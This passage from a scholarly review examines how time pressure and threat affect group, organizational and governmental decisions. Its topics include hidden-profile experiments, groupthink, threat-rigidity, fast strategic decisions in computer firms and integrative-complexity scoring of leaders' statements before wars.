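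| What members had during the discussion | Hurried groups that chose the better drug | Unhurried groups that chose the better drug |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Fact sheets | 7 of 30 (23%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Fact sheets with private facts underlined | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The result contradicted Bowman's prediction that pressure would help groups notice the private facts. Overall, 27 per cent of hurried groups and 45 per cent of unhurried ones chose the better drug. Hurried groups talked for 218 seconds on average and unhurried groups for 715. Nobody cut the hurried groups off; they stopped because they thought they had an answer.

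The table suggests that extra time helps mainly groups that have access to the information during discussion. Groups working from memory gained nothing from a longer discussion, perhaps because members had soon said all they could remember. The difference between the rows was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. However, the published version of the experiment, *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), by Bowman and Gwen Wittenbaum, also reports that the advantage of low pressure was greatest when groups had access to the information. Karau's dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, is consistent with this. Its groups kept their fact sheets, and time pressure led to poorer decisions, though the effect depended on how strongly members agreed at the start.

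The attentional focus model can accommodate all of these results, which Bowman counts as a weakness. One can say after the experiment that private facts stood out for Kelly and Karau's hurried groups and shared facts for Bowman's, but the model does not predict beforehand which kind will stand out. The attempt to explain why hurried individuals sometimes favor bad news and sometimes good has the same problem.

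More time does not reliably improve group decisions either. Bowman cites work in which seated groups talked longer than standing groups but made no better choices. Bowman also cites work in which mock juries reached their decisions in much the same way under different time limits. Among the Dutch board members, how long a group talked did not predict whether it found the best candidate.

### Right answers per hour

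Moore and Tenney (2012), in *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, argue that some of the disagreement about deadlines comes from confusing performance, which is how good the result is, with productivity, which is how much a group gets done for the time it spends. In their review, time pressure generally lowers performance, because hurried groups explore less and fall back on familiar methods. But each additional minute adds less than the one before, so a shorter meeting can be more productive even when it ends in a worse decision.

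By Bowman's averages, hurried groups, taking 218 seconds per decision, would make about 16 decisions in an hour and get 4.4 right, while unhurried groups would make 5 and get 2.3 right. Hurrying nearly doubles the number of right answers per hour, but it also raises the number of wrong ones from 3 to 12. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, more often than either group. As with individuals, the faster pace suits a series of small choices better than a single serious one.

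### The wish for closure

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski attributes hurried judgment to the need for cognitive closure, a desire for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. This need makes people seize on early information and then freeze on the conclusion they reach. Time pressure increases the need because leaving a question open is harder on people who are hurried. In a 1983 study by Kruglanski and Tallie Freund, hurried people relied more on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and starting numbers, but less so when they expected others to evaluate their judgments.

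The desire for closure affects how groups treat dissenters, because dissent delays a decision. In 1991 Kruglanski and Donna Webster reported that groups judged a dissenting member more harshly when the dissent came close to the deadline than when it came early. An objection may therefore get a worse hearing simply because it comes late. This is a problem in a crisis, when the best intelligence often arrives late.

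Time pressure can also shift power within a group. Bowman's review cites studies in which hurried members deferred more to the leader and speaking time became less equal. *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, 2022) reports an experiment with 142 four-person teams in which perceived time pressure hurt mixed-gender teams more than single-gender ones, partly because members withdrew from the team. *Is a Meeting Worth the Time?* (Medvec, Berger and colleagues, 2004) notes that an executive may not want new information to surface and may use a meeting to push a decision through. It suggests collecting information from each member privately when the aim is to learn what members know.

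### Groupthink

Groupthink is Irving Janis's name for a cohesive group's drive for agreement that crowds out realistic appraisal of options. Janis, a psychologist, developed the theory in a 1972 book about American foreign policy, which blamed groupthink for failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. It has roughly four stages:

1. Certain conditions make groupthink likely. The members are close to one another, cut off from outside opinion and under stress, their leader openly promotes one option, and they have no orderly procedure for deciding.
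2. Members begin to value agreement above an accurate view of the problem.
3. Symptoms appear. Members feel that the group cannot fail and has right on its side, explain away warnings, and think of opponents as evil or stupid. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, press dissenters to conform, and shield the leader from unwelcome information.
4. The decision suffers in predictable ways. The group considers few options, searches poorly for information, overlooks the risks of its favorite, and makes no plan for what to do if it fails.

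Laboratory tests, run with teams of students, have mostly covered the beginning and end of Janis's groupthink sequence. Of the conditions he proposed, directive leadership has the most support. In experiments by Matie Flowers in 1977 and Carrie Leana in 1985, teams whose leaders pushed a solution or discouraged participation came up with fewer options. Cohesion, the condition Janis stressed most, has much less support. Flowers found no effect, and Leana's cohesive teams censored themselves less than the others. A 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues helps explain this. It found that cohesion based on liking one another tended to go with worse decisions, and cohesion based on commitment to the task with better ones.

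Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found results closer to Janis's in 1992. Their groups of three made poor decisions when members both felt like a team and feared public failure, and groups with a ready excuse for failing did better. Turner and Pratkanis keep cohesion and threat in their explanation of groupthink, but they conclude that members agree in order to protect the group's good opinion of itself. This implies that leaders should make it less embarrassing to be wrong.

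Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller harshly criticized groupthink theory in a 1993 review, arguing that it rested on case studies of fiascoes and that experiments had not supported the whole model. Janis also knew how his cases ended, so hindsight and outcome biases may have distorted his readings of them. Political scientists have since tested the theory on coded historical records, which allow a wider comparison. James Esser's 1998 review was more favorable and concluded that the theory was still a valuable source of research ideas.

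Defenders of groupthink theory can fairly reply that experiments on students who have just met are a weak test of a theory about close advisers. But setting those experiments aside leaves the main claim dependent on the cases that Aldag and Fuller distrust. The symptoms are a useful list of things to watch for in a meeting, though there is little evidence that they form a single syndrome caused by cohesion.

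Bowman treats time pressure as one of the stresses in Janis's account of groupthink, and notes that several later versions make it a central cause. Some evidence supports this. In a 1997 experiment by Kelly and colleagues, groups working on problems with a correct answer relied more on pressure to conform when they were under time pressure. Kruglanski and Webster's work on dissenters also suggests that deadlines make groups less tolerant of disagreement.

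Bowman's hurried groups neglected information and picked the worse option, though they were not close-knit and had no directive leader. Time pressure alone can evidently produce some of the defects Janis described, so finding them in a rushed decision doesn't prove groupthink. If the cause was a shortage of time, replacing the advisers or breaking up their friendships would do little good.

### Groups that never decide

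Some groups fail by continuing to deliberate without acting when every option looks bad, which is called decision inertia. *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies* (Fradera, 2015) summarizes a 2015 study of this by Laurence Alison and colleagues, who ran a two-day simulation of an aircraft crashing over a city. Nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies, including the police, transport, health services and science advisers, worked in separate rooms and received the data their agency would normally get. The researchers focused on six issues that an expert panel had identified as critical.

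When an issue needed more than two agencies, successful action was more likely if people felt time pressure. Without it, they kept gathering information inside their own agency instead of coordinating with the others. The researchers think these people were avoiding choices they expected to regret. In such cases, a flawed decision can be better than none, because people can monitor and correct it and don't have to keep thinking about a choice they haven't made.

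The two sets of groups faced different obstacles, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Bowman's. Bowman's students sat around one table and could share a fact at any moment, so hurrying mainly cut their discussion short. The responders had to turn away from work in their own room to reach the people who held the missing information, and urgency gave them a reason to do it. The simulation is also weaker evidence that the deadline itself made the difference, because deadlines were not assigned to issues at random and the urgent issues may have been clearer about who had to do what.

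One issue, the handover from the emergency services to the local authority, went well without a clear deadline. The strategy unit had made it an explicit goal from early on. Agencies spent less time discussing it internally and more time talking to one another, and they planned it while the initial response was still going on. A clear goal may therefore have some of the same effect as a deadline. Fradera suggests that organizations could also set artificial deadlines or spell out unstated ones. Such deadlines are safer for sharing facts between agencies or taking reversible steps than for making irreversible choices.

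## How organizations respond to threat: rigidity, centralization and fast strategic choice

Organizations in trouble often carry on with the work they know best, as did the responders in Alison's simulation who kept gathering information inside their own agency. The best-known explanation is threat-rigidity, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981. They argued that threat narrows the use of information and concentrates control, pushing people and organizations toward familiar responses. Because the theory concerns danger and has little to do with deadlines, it offers an alternative to time pressure as an explanation whenever a hurried organization handles a crisis badly.

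### Falling back on the familiar

In this theory, a threat is an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests, as Amabile and Conti (1999) explain in a study of a company that was cutting staff. Staw and colleagues argued that under threat, people attend to less information and consult fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people, usually higher up. Both changes make an organization more likely to do whatever it has practiced most.

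Staw and colleagues expected the same pattern in individuals, groups and whole organizations, but they ran no new test of it. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, their evidence on individuals came mostly from stress experiments of the 1940s and 1950s, their evidence on groups from research into cohesion and conformity, and their evidence on organizations from studies of crisis and retrenchment. They acknowledged that these literatures use overlapping but not equivalent ideas of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. For example, a frightened person who notices fewer signals on a screen may have little in common with a company whose president starts approving every purchase.

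Staw and colleagues expected rigidity to help when conditions change gradually and to harm when change is so radical that past learning no longer applies. For example, a company may get through a mild recession by cutting the same costs as last time. But if its customers have left for a new technology, making the same cuts may use up the time and money it needs to change. People inside the organization find it hard to tell which situation they are in.

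Staw and colleagues predict that a group's response to threat depends on what members blame and whether they expect to succeed. If members blame an outside force and think they can beat it, they rally around the leader and put pressure on dissenters. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls, dissent appears and control loosens. Staw and colleagues also pointed out that every case Janis used to develop the theory of groupthink involved an external threat, so threat may have caused the problems he attributed to cohesion. That would fit the experiments in which cohesion did little harm.

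### Tests of the theory

Some later work supports the claim about information. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. Members who experienced the disagreement as a threat held more firmly to their initial views and processed information with more bias than those who experienced it as a challenge.

The claim about control has had less support in studies of small groups. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, told 78 students at a US Navy technical school that each would work with a partner, either a lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman, but the partner was a recording. On each of 25 slides, students judged which of two checkerboard patterns had more white, saw the partner's answer, and then gave a final answer. Half the students expected the experimenters to release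 a little tear gas into the room and heard that only their own final score would count for the team.

The stressed students deferred more than the unstressed students to both the lieutenant and the seaman. If threat concentrates control at the top, they should have deferred more to the lieutenant but less to the seaman. When the partner disagreed, students paired with the lieutenant kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time without stress and 41 per cent with it. For students paired with the seaman, the figures were 73 per cent and 60 per cent.

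The slides had no clear right answer, so students lost nothing by listening to the partner, and they may have welcomed a second opinion because they were responsible for the team's score. The partner's answer also appeared automatically every time, whereas a real subordinate has to speak up. Driskell and Salas mention simulated landings in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. Even if stress makes a leader more willing to listen, subordinates may not speak up.

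Control can also shift to whoever seems to know most. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment with 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power. When the expert was competent, participants were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person. When the expert was incompetent, the leader was more likely to have the most influence.

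Rigidity may cause trouble as well as result from it. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five young Australian firms that grew rapidly around the time of the global financial crisis, and concluded that rigid performance management was likely to add to the stress on the firms. The study can't show how common this is, because it covered only five firms, all unusually successful.

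DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed more than four decades of threat-rigidity research (*Old Habits Die Hard*, *Journal of Management*, 2025). They found that the theory had become popular in many fields, but that researchers had often departed from its assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. The number of papers that invoke the theory is therefore a poor guide to how well researchers have tested it. The reviewers call for studies of which threats produce rigid responses, under what conditions, and how the effects change over time.

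### When losses encourage risk

Prospect theory, which holds that people gamble to avoid losses, leads to the rival prediction that an organization facing a threat will try something new and risky. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, try to reconcile the two theories by separating the loss of resources, such as money, from the loss of control over events. They expect leaders who fear losing resources to take risks, and leaders who fear losing control to return to established routines. They cite a university that adopted new budgeting practices when it risked losing funds, and activist organizations that adopted conventional structures to keep control.

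Managers seem to distinguish threats to resources from threats to control. In earlier studies that George and colleagues cite, ratings of the two correlated at only 0.50 to 0.56, so a manager could see one without the other. But their article offers propositions and no new data, and a crisis usually threatens both. In unclear cases, they expect an organization to make symbolic changes in one direction and real changes in the other. This is plausible but makes the theory hard to refute.

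The two theories also describe different aspects of a decision, because a familiar response can be risky. A general who meets a new weapon with old tactics is being rigid and taking a great risk, so one observer could count that decision as support for threat-rigidity and another as support for prospect theory.

### Whether authority moves upward

Many governments plan for crises on the assumption that authority should, and will, move to the top, because ordinary bureaucracy passes decisions through too many layers to act quickly in an emergency. In a 1993 article reprinted in Arjen Boin's collection *Crisis Management*, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin asked whether authority does move this way. They pointed out that "centralization" can mean that a few top officials make the decisions, that a national government takes over from local authorities, as Japan's later did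 at Fukushima in 2011, or that the public accepts a strong leader with emergency powers.

Much of the evidence for centralization came from international confrontations, in which researchers watched presidents and their advisers. 't Hart and colleagues looked at a wider range of crises, and at people on the scene as well as at the top. They found several other patterns:

- **Informal decentralization.** After an explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight managers still hoped for a Moon landing, while the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, were more aware of the danger. Ground control gradually gave the crew a larger part in getting the ship home.
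- **Formal decentralization.** American presidents since Eisenhower have authorized some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a first strike destroys Washington. Fear that the Soviet Union could eliminate the top of the command system in minutes was a reason to delegate.
- **Rivalry between agencies.** Agencies may compete harder in a crisis, because their reputations and future budgets are at stake.
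- **Paralysis.** During unrest in Amsterdam in 1966, a newspaper under attack sent the mayor increasingly urgent calls for help. He ignored the notes and did not even tell his advisers about them.
- **Action on the spot.** When the Summerland leisure center on the Isle of Man caught fire in 1973, nobody had planned a central response and there was no time to organize one, so people at the scene acted on their own.
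- **Evasion.** Leaders may insist that a crisis belongs to someone else, for example by treating an industrial dispute as a matter for the police.

'T Hart and colleagues also found that leaders sometimes make no decision, and that this is not always a failure. In 1985 British fans attacked Italian fans at the Heysel Stadium in Brussels before a European football final, and the panic killed 39 people. Officials simply neglected to agree on how to handle calls from relatives who had watched the disaster on television. But the interior minister deliberately let officials at the stadium choose whether to play the match, because he thought they could judge better, and he accepted responsibility for whatever they decided. Police and judicial authorities chose not to arrest suspects in the stands because they had too few officers. Critics accused the minister of indifference, but 't Hart and colleagues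 thought these critics cared little about whether staying out had been useful.

Heysel also shows how strict central control can fail. As the fighting escalated over 25 minutes, some constables and junior officers could see the danger. They had no specific orders to act, could not reach their commander, and were not allowed to contact anyone higher in the chain of command. Emergency services often use a strict hierarchy because they expect it to make them more effective, but at Heysel it kept these officers from acting.

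'T Hart and colleagues used such cases to derive eight hypotheses about how the course of a crisis depends on how much time people think they have and how the organization worked beforehand.

| Perceived time pressure | Organization before the crisis | Expected at the top | Expected on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Rigid hierarchy | Further centralization | Paralysis |
| High | Flexible | Informal decentralization or evasion | Action on the spot |
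| Low | Rigid hierarchy | Centralization and rivalry between agencies | Planned procedures and rivalry |
| Low | Flexible | Formal decentralization and rivalry | Varied local action and rivalry |

't Hart and colleagues expect rivalry to grow when there is more time, because agencies put their differences aside only when action seems urgent. This fits the results of Alison's simulation, but the table is still a set of hypotheses. The examples show that centralization is not inevitable. They don't show how often each pattern occurs, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the exceptions.

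### Fast deciders in the computer industry

Fast and slow decisions are easier to compare in companies, because a researcher can interview everyone involved. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the technology and the competition were changing rapidly. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team, traced ten major decisions, and timed each one from the first deliberate step to a commitment to act.

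| | Four fast firms | Four slow firms |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.5 to 4 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Regular operations meetings per week | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Options considered | 2 to 4, always at the same time | 2, usually one after the other |
| Chief executive had an experienced adviser | Yes, in all four | No |
| Sales trend, 1983 to 1984 | Up in all four | Flat in three, down in one |

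The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, contrary to the usual expectation. They closely followed current figures such as bookings, cash, inventory and engineering milestones, some of them daily. The slow teams used fewer current figures, and one of them spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Eisenhardt suggests that following current information helps executives notice problems sooner and build intuition through constant exposure to real situations.

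The fast teams also considered several options at once, without analyzing any in great depth. One firm, which Eisenhardt calls Zap, needed cash and negotiated with several possible partners while pursuing bank loans, venture capital and a share offering. When its favorite partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. A slow firm, Presidential, spent nine months on one product option. After that option collapsed, it needed another five months to find a new one. In simulations by Payne and colleagues, breadth also worked better than depth when time was very short.

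Neither the amount of conflict in a team nor the concentration of power at the top predicted the team's speed. Some autocratic chief executives were slow because they worked alone, with too little information and too much else to do. All four fast teams followed a rule that one executive called "consensus with qualification." They tried to reach agreement, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the executive whose area was most affected. Teams that insisted on full consensus waited until opponents left the company or a deadline forced a choice.

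The slow teams decided poorly when deadlines forced them to act quickly. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on a single product idea for almost a year. When the team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, he consulted no one and chose another product that nobody had seriously analyzed.

The fast firms did better afterwards. Zap's sales grew by 25 to 100 per cent a quarter, while Presidential's fell by 30 per cent in the following year and another slow firm, Neutron, went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls the evidence linking speed to performance "tenuous," since performance depends on many other things. Sales were already rising at all four fast firms and at none of the slow ones, and it is easier to decide quickly when business is going well. She also used the same eight cases to form her conclusions and to support them. An earlier study of four microcomputer firms, *Strategic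 Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (1988), also linked speed to good results, but Eisenhardt co-wrote it, so it provides little independent confirmation.

Several of the measures relied on the executives' own opinions. Chief executives rated their firms' effectiveness, and the researchers judged a decision partly by whether the team still supported it. Outcome bias may lead executives at a thriving company to remember a hurried decision as bold. The interviewers reduced this risk by asking what happened and when, and by comparing accounts from several people.

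Survivorship bias may also make fast decisions look safer than they were. Eisenhardt included firms that later did badly, but her sample could not include any company that a rash decision had already put out of business by 1984. She warns that an impulsive chief executive who decided quickly without these habits might make fatal errors.

The fast firms still had weeks or months to decide, much longer than a weekend bank rescue allows. The most useful part of their example is what they had in place beforehand, including current figures, a trusted adviser and a rule for settling disagreements. A government could prepare these before a crisis.

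### Larger studies of speed and quality

Later studies broadened the support for a link between speed and performance. In *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues cite Judge and Miller (1991) and Baum and Wally (2003) as evidence that firms that make strategic decisions quickly tend to perform better, especially in fast-changing industries.

Shepherd and colleagues examined 117 strategic decisions and interviewed six top managers to learn how a team can make decisions that are both fast and good. They focused on behavioral integration, the degree to which executives work together, share information and decide jointly, and concluded that it improves speed as well as quality. In their account, executives who already share information waste less time on political maneuvering and understand one another sooner. They are also less likely to leave an important fact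 with one person, as groups with a hidden profile do.

Shepherd and colleagues, however, define quality as how far a decision met its objectives and helped the organization perform, which is closer to outcome quality than to process quality. Success may itself make a team work together better, and a field study of past decisions can't easily rule this out.

Shepherd and others found in 2021 that faster decisions tended to be better only under some conditions. They tended to be worse where the environment was both changing quickly and hostile, with few resources or opportunities. Eisenhardt's firms worked in an industry that was changing quickly, but demand was growing at double-digit rates, so a company could recover from some mistakes by selling to new customers. A crisis is usually much closer to the hostile case, so the success of fast computer companies is a weak reason for a government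 to hurry.

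## Comparing international crises by how leaders reasoned

Eisenhardt could interview the executives whose decisions she timed, but researchers studying how governments decided between war and peace usually have only documents. Some of them code what leaders wrote and said during a crisis, and compare crises that ended in war with those that did not. Others read historians' accounts and rate how well each government went about deciding.

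### Time and choice in 1914

Ole Holsti, an American political scientist, began this kind of work in the 1960s. He studied messages that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War, coding them for signs of how much time and how many options the leaders thought they had. The leaders wrote more about time pressure as the war came closer. They also tended to think their own government had no choice but their opponents did.

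These beliefs are dangerous when both sides hold them, because each government waits for the other to back down. Short ultimatums left little time to correct the mistake. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its demands, and Germany later gave Russia 12 hours to halt its mobilization.

Holsti compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers also felt short of time but tried to slow events down and leave the Soviet leaders a way out. Two crises can't show that this explains why only the first led to war, since the governments of 1962 also had nuclear weapons to fear. It is also hard to know whether leaders who claim to have no choice believe it or want someone else to take the blame for a war.

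### Scoring an argument from 1 to 7

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how far a text distinguishes several sides of an issue and connects them. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, call the first part differentiation and the second integration. A text is differentiated if it treats at least two views or aspects of the issue as legitimate. It is integrated if it also relates them to each other, for example by describing a trade-off. These invented statements come from a minister whose main port is under blockade:

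| Score | Statement | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The blockade is a crime, and the only answer is to break it. Everybody knows that." | One view, without qualification |
| 3 | "The blockade is keeping food from our people. But our neighbor has good reason to worry about the weapons that rebels receive through this port." | Two legitimate concerns, not connected |
| 5 | "Inspectors at the docks could let the food in and keep the weapons out. The more ships they search, the later the food arrives, so we need to agree on how many." | Two concerns joined by a compromise and a trade-off |

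A score of 7 requires a general principle that explains how the parts of the problem affect one another. Even scores go to texts that only hint at the next level. The score measures how an argument is structured, so a minister could score 5 while calling for war or 1 while calling for peace.

*The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010) describes the scoring procedure. Researchers pick paragraphs at random, remove as many clues as they can about who wrote them and when, and shuffle them. Scorers must first show that they agree closely with an expert, and a second scorer checks 10 to 20 per cent of the paragraphs. Each data point is usually the average score of five or more paragraphs.

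*Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) reports lower complexity scores for material that people produced with little prior thought and under strict time limits. A leader may therefore score low because the text was a hurried draft, even if the decision behind it took weeks.

### Before wars and surprise attacks

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises. Two led to war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. The Berlin blockade of 1948, the Cuban missile crisis and the 1911 Agadir crisis between France and Germany over Morocco did not. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. Complexity fell as both wars approached but held steady or rose in the peaceful cases.

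The statistical test counts messages, but there were only five crises. If their average scores had been ordered at random, the two that ended in war would still have scored lowest one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick two crises from five. Later studies therefore matter more than the statistical significance of the first one. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) scored United Nations speeches on the Middle East from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Israeli and Arab speeches became markedly simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

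Complexity can also fall before a crisis that ends without war. Raphael's *Integrative Complexity Theory and Forecasting International Crises* (1982) examines American and Soviet statements about Berlin from 1946 to 1962. Complexity fell on both sides in the months before the crises of 1948 and 1961, then rose during them, and neither crisis ended in war.

*Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) examined nine twentieth-century crises that ended in a surprise attack. The attackers' integrative complexity was lower two to four weeks before the attack than three months before it. The victims' complexity rose from that point until one week before the attack, then dropped to about the attackers' level once the attack came.

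Suedfeld and Bluck suggest that a drop in an opponent's complexity may be one warning of an attack. All nine of the crises they studied ended in an attack, so we can't tell from them how often complexity drops without an attack following. Suppose that one confrontation in 50 ends in a surprise attack, and that complexity drops before 90 per cent of those attacks and in 20 per cent of the other confrontations. Among 1,000 confrontations, complexity would drop in 18 that ended in attack and 196 that didn't, so the chance of attack after a drop would be 18 in 214, or about 8 per cent. That is four times the starting risk, which is a reason to watch the opponent more closely but not a good reason to strike first.

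### Exhaustion or economy of effort

One explanation for the drops is disruptive stress, in which severe and prolonged pressure wears out a leader's capacity for complex thought. Robert E. Lee, who led the main Confederate army in the American Civil War, seems to fit this explanation. His average score fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army ran short of men and supplies. His score recovered as soon as he decided to surrender.

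Suedfeld's own alternative is the cognitive manager model. Complex thinking takes time, energy and attention, so a good decision maker uses only as much of it as the problem deserves and other problems allow. Complexity should rise when a hard problem first appears, level off, and fall only if the problem outlasts the leader's resources and exhaustion sets in. Unlike the stress explanation, the model predicts the early rise and treats some simple reasoning as a sensible way to save effort.

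*The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) found some support for both ideas. Kennedy's advisers reasoned with moderate complexity even at the most dangerous moments. Their complexity scores rose while they were weighing solutions and fell as their options narrowed. The scores of President Kennedy and his brother Robert, who knew of a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey, did not fall. They may have been less exhausted because they could see a way out.

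Exhaustion is a poor explanation for surprise attacks. Attackers choose the date and are under less pressure from events than a government trying to guess what its enemy is planning, yet the complexity of the attackers' reasoning falls first. A government that has already decided to attack may have no more need to weigh both sides. If so, a falling score is a sign that the leaders have made their decision, and giving them more rest or time at that stage would change little. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of when the leaders made up their minds.

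A low integrative complexity score does not prove that a decision was bad. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain reasoned with fairly high complexity at the Munich conference of 1938, and that Hitler, who scored low, outmaneuvered him. Winston Churchill's simpler view, that Nazi Germany understood only force, has a better reputation today. Integrative complexity measures only part of the quality of a decision process, because it can show that a leader acknowledged another side but not whether the leader looked for the right information.

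### Speeches by staff, for an audience

Leaders' public texts may not reflect how they reasoned, because speechwriters often write them and leaders choose their words for effect. A president may argue in simple terms to look firm, or in complex terms to look reasonable while planning no concession.

Speechwriters do not seem to be a major obstacle to judging leaders' reasoning from their speeches. Suedfeld and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in average complexity between the prepared and spontaneous speeches of Canadian prime ministers. Leaders also tend to edit important statements heavily or choose writers who think as they do. In some systems, though, a speech clearly does not reflect the speaker's own reasoning, as with the British Speech from the Throne, which officials write and the monarch reads.

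Whether leaders simplify only for show is harder to settle. If they do, their public statements should become simpler before a war while their private ones stay complex. Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found a difference between public and private texts and three that did not. One of the two, the study of Cuba, found that private statements were significantly more complex.

Other evidence comes from people with no opponent to impress. Students' scores dropped in a noisy laboratory and as a stressful examination approached. During periods of great social stress, novelists and scientists wrote more simply about subjects unrelated to the crisis. Governments planning a surprise attack also seem to have had good reason to sound open-minded, but they did not. Someone defending the objection could answer that these governments wanted to look immovable, or that even a diary is written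 for posterity, but the objection would then be impossible to test.

This dispute matters to anyone asking what pressure does to judgment, but an intelligence analyst who wants only a warning can ignore it, because a drop may be informative whatever its cause. The experiments with students are the best evidence that stress simplifies thought itself, but their stress was mild and their decisions unimportant.

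### Scoring by computer

Trained people can score only two or three paragraphs a minute, so researchers have long wanted software to do the scoring. In his 2010 report, Suedfeld tested Profiler Plus, a program that the political psychologist Margaret Hermann and colleagues use to profile leaders. It counts words that suggest nuance, such as "possibly," and words that suggest certainty, such as "absolutely." Its scores hardly matched the human ones, with a correlation of 0.13 on passages from training materials and 0.12 on 664 paragraphs of speeches by two militant leaders, Muqtada al-Sadr in Iraq and Hassan Nasrallah in Lebanon. Correlations that low mean that one score accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

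Suedfeld then compared the two methods on the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, using 1,255 paragraphs from 49 speeches and interviews by the Georgian president, Mikheil Saakashvili. The human scores fell when tension rose after Russia shot down a Georgian drone, recovered during negotiations, and fell steeply when the war began. The program's scores rose from the start through the negotiations, so they did not reflect the first period of tension. The comparison covers only one leader in one war, and the fall during the fighting came too late to predict the war.

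Researchers have also studied Vladimir Putin's 2022 decision to invade Ukraine by running his interviews through Profiler Plus and comparing his complexity score with those of 214 other leaders. The method treats complexity as a stable trait, so it is poorly suited to showing whether his reasoning became simpler as the invasion approached.

Newer software tries to measure integrative complexity directly. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) presents a machine-learning model that uses grammatical features of a text. The model beat earlier programs by almost 25 per cent on the official test for human scorers, using a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels.

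Automation makes it possible to compare far more crises. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, built a dataset of complexity scores for the leaders of three great powers. Complexity tended to be low before the events that set off crises, and it was lower after a crisis began with violence. But leaders reasoned with higher complexity when they faced a threat to their country's existence or a threat of grave damage. This fits better with the idea that leaders put more effort into decisions that matter more than with the idea that danger wears them out.

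Low complexity also went with more extreme responses, but the link was no longer significant once Morrison accounted for how violent the trigger was and how grave the threat was. This suggests that some of the link came from the situation leaders faced. *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), Morrison's larger analysis of American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders since the nineteenth century, did find that lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths after controlling for several other factors. Complexity was not significantly related to who started the violence or who succeeded.

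### Defects of process in nineteen crises

A more direct approach is to rate the decision process itself. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked at 19 crises that American presidents handled between 1945 and 1975. The second author is the Irving Janis of groupthink. They checked each crisis for seven defects:

- leaving out important options
- leaving out important objectives
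- ignoring the risks of the favored option
- searching poorly for information
- reading the information in a biased way
- never returning to options rejected early
- making no plans for carrying out the decision or for its failure

Outside experts rated the outcome of each crisis. Crises in which leaders' reasoning had more defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

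In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that new evidence showed the sources used by Herek and colleagues to be incomplete, and he questioned their criteria and conclusions. They replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

Correcting Cuba alone would change the overall result very little. The correlation is the average product of each case's defect and outcome scores, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If Cuba had 1.5 standard deviations fewer defects than average and an outcome one standard deviation better, it would add about 1.5 ÷ 19, or 0.08, to the strength of the correlation. The larger worry is that if the sources were incomplete for the best-documented crisis, they were probably no better for the other 18.

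Hindsight could distort the results more. Suppose defects are unrelated to outcomes, half of all crises end badly, and crises have three defects on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If coders who know the ending find one extra defect in each crisis that ended badly, the correlation between defects and bad outcomes will be 0.32. If they find two, it will be 0.55. Hiding the endings from coders would not fully solve this, because most would recognize the Bay of Pigs, and the historians they read also knew how it ended and looked for ignored warnings.

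Random coding errors, by contrast, weaken the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5 and these errors make up 30 per cent of the variation in the defect counts, researchers will observe only about 0.42. Nobody knows which of these distortions is larger. Some crises may also be so hard or sudden that they produce both a poor process and a poor outcome, with neither causing the other.

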